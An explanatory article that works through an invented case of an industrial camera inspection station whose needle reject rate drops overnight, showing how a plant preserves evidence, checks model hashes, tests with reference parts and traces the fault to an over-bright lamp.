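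A factory that buys its camera station benefits from the vendor's legal duties, while one that builds its own generally counts as the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. In both cases, the required records would mostly help with changes to software and settings, and less with physical changes such as a dimmed lamp or an oil film on the needles.

### The reject rate falls overnight

Neither the guidance nor the laws describe how to work through a particular alarm. This invented example shows one way to do it. A camera station normally rejects 2% of the needles it inspects. On Tuesday morning, the shift manager sees that it rejected eight of the night shift's 1,700 needles, or about 0.5%, instead of the usual 34.

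If needles fail independently, so few rejects would occur by chance less than once in a million nights. But bad needles often come in batches, so the manager also checks earlier nights. If several had fewer than ten rejects, the alarm may be false. None did, and up to 26 defective needles may have passed inspection.

The manager starts with the safe fallback, which is to stop relying on the station's verdicts, send new needles to a holding area and block shipment of the night's production. Inspecting all 1,700 by hand would take 28 hours at one a minute, so inspectors start with any that a customer needs urgently. The fallback doesn't rule out any cause, but it means that waiting does little harm.

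Next, before anyone restarts the computer or cleans the lens, a technician preserves the evidence by copying the working memory, disk, settings, PLC program, logs and raw pictures to storage that the station can't alter. The log should match 61,200 pictures, 36 for each needle. If thousands are missing, later checks on the pictures can't clear the station for the whole night.

The needles in the reject bin are also evidence. If the log shows 34 rejections but the bin holds eight needles, the model worked, and the fault lies with the reject mechanism, its PLC program or a person at the bin. Here the log also shows eight rejections, so the mechanism did not fail to act on the model's output.

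#### Changes and hashes

The change log has two entries. Maintenance replaced the lamp at 21:50, just before the shift, and a new batch of steel arrived on the line at 2:00. Rejects normally come about every 14 minutes, too rarely to pinpoint when the problem started, so the technician plots the defect scores of all the pictures. The scores fell at the start of the shift, four hours before the new steel arrived, so the steel can't be the original cause.

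The log contains no approved change to the model or the tolerances, but someone could have made a routine update without recording it. The lamp now seems the most likely cause, though someone could also have used the maintenance visit to hide another change.

On a clean computer, the technician compares hashes of the model, the image-preparation software and the settings with those of the approved versions, and does the same for the weights in the memory copy. If everything matches, a swapped model, a changed threshold and altered weights in memory are all very unlikely. The approved model was running on Monday, so a flaw introduced before approval can't explain a sudden change unless something new in the pictures triggered it.

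A mismatch would show that something other than the lamp had changed. It wouldn't prove an attack, because an interrupted update or a failing disk can also alter a file. In this example, all the hashes match.

#### Known parts and raw pictures

An operator now runs ten reference needles with defects close to the limit through the station, with the new lamp still in place. If the station has started to miss three quarters of such defects, the chance that it would reject all ten is about one in a million (0.25^10). Ten rejections would practically rule out a general loss of sensitivity to these defects. The remaining explanations would be that the needles have improved, that the station misses a type of defect not included in the reference set, or that the tampering doesn't affect results for the test parts.

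The station passes seven of the ten needles. A colleague confirms under a microscope that the needles still have their defects, so nobody has swapped them, and better production can no longer be the whole explanation.

To find which half of the station is at fault, the technician runs last night's raw pictures through the approved software on the clean computer. If it rejects about 34 needles, the lamp, lens and camera did not cause the problem, and something on the station's own computer changed the results even though the hashes matched. If it rejects the same eight, the station processed its pictures correctly, and the cause lies in the pictures or the needles.

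It rejects the same eight. The technician then compares today's picture of one reference needle with its picture from the day of approval. Since the needle hasn't changed, any difference comes from the lamp, the optics, the camera or the data connection. A grey patch in the background is 30% brighter at the same exposure setting, and a faint scratch has almost disappeared. No two raw frames from the night have the same hash, which rules out exact replay of old pictures.

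#### Independent measurements

If pictures become 30% brighter, a handheld light meter can show whether the lamp is brighter or the picture data has been altered. If the meter also shows 30% more light, the brighter pictures are genuine. If it shows the normal light level, something between the lamp and the archive has changed the pictures, such as the camera's amplification or a program on the network.

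Inspectors also have to find out how many bad needles got through. They pick 300 of the 1,692 accepted needles at random and examine them under a microscope, which takes about five hours. If 26 of the accepted needles were defective, the chance of finding none in the sample would be less than 1%, so a clean sample would nearly rule out that many missed defects. It would also suggest that many of the usual rejects had been false alarms. If 13 were defective, the chance of a clean sample would be about 8%, so it is weaker evidence against smaller numbers of defects. If the inspectors find even one defective needle, the plant should inspect the whole night's production.

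#### When to call the security team

If the meter confirms that the lamp is too bright, the manager still has to find out why. If the lamp's part number and the purchase records both show that the storeroom supplied the wrong model, a maintenance error is by far the most likely explanation. If the lamp is the approved model and somebody has turned up its power without recording the change, the manager should call the security team, even though a well-meaning technician may have done it.

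Any one of four results justifies calling the team at once, without finishing the other checks: an unexplained hash mismatch, a gap in the logs, different verdicts from the station and the clean computer, or a light meter reading that doesn't match the pictures. The plant should also tell the station's vendor, which may have its own duty to report, and any customer who has already received needles from that night.

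Before the station goes back into use, maintenance fits the right lamp, and the operator repeats the test with the reference needles and adds some known to be good. The overly bright pictures stay out of the training data.
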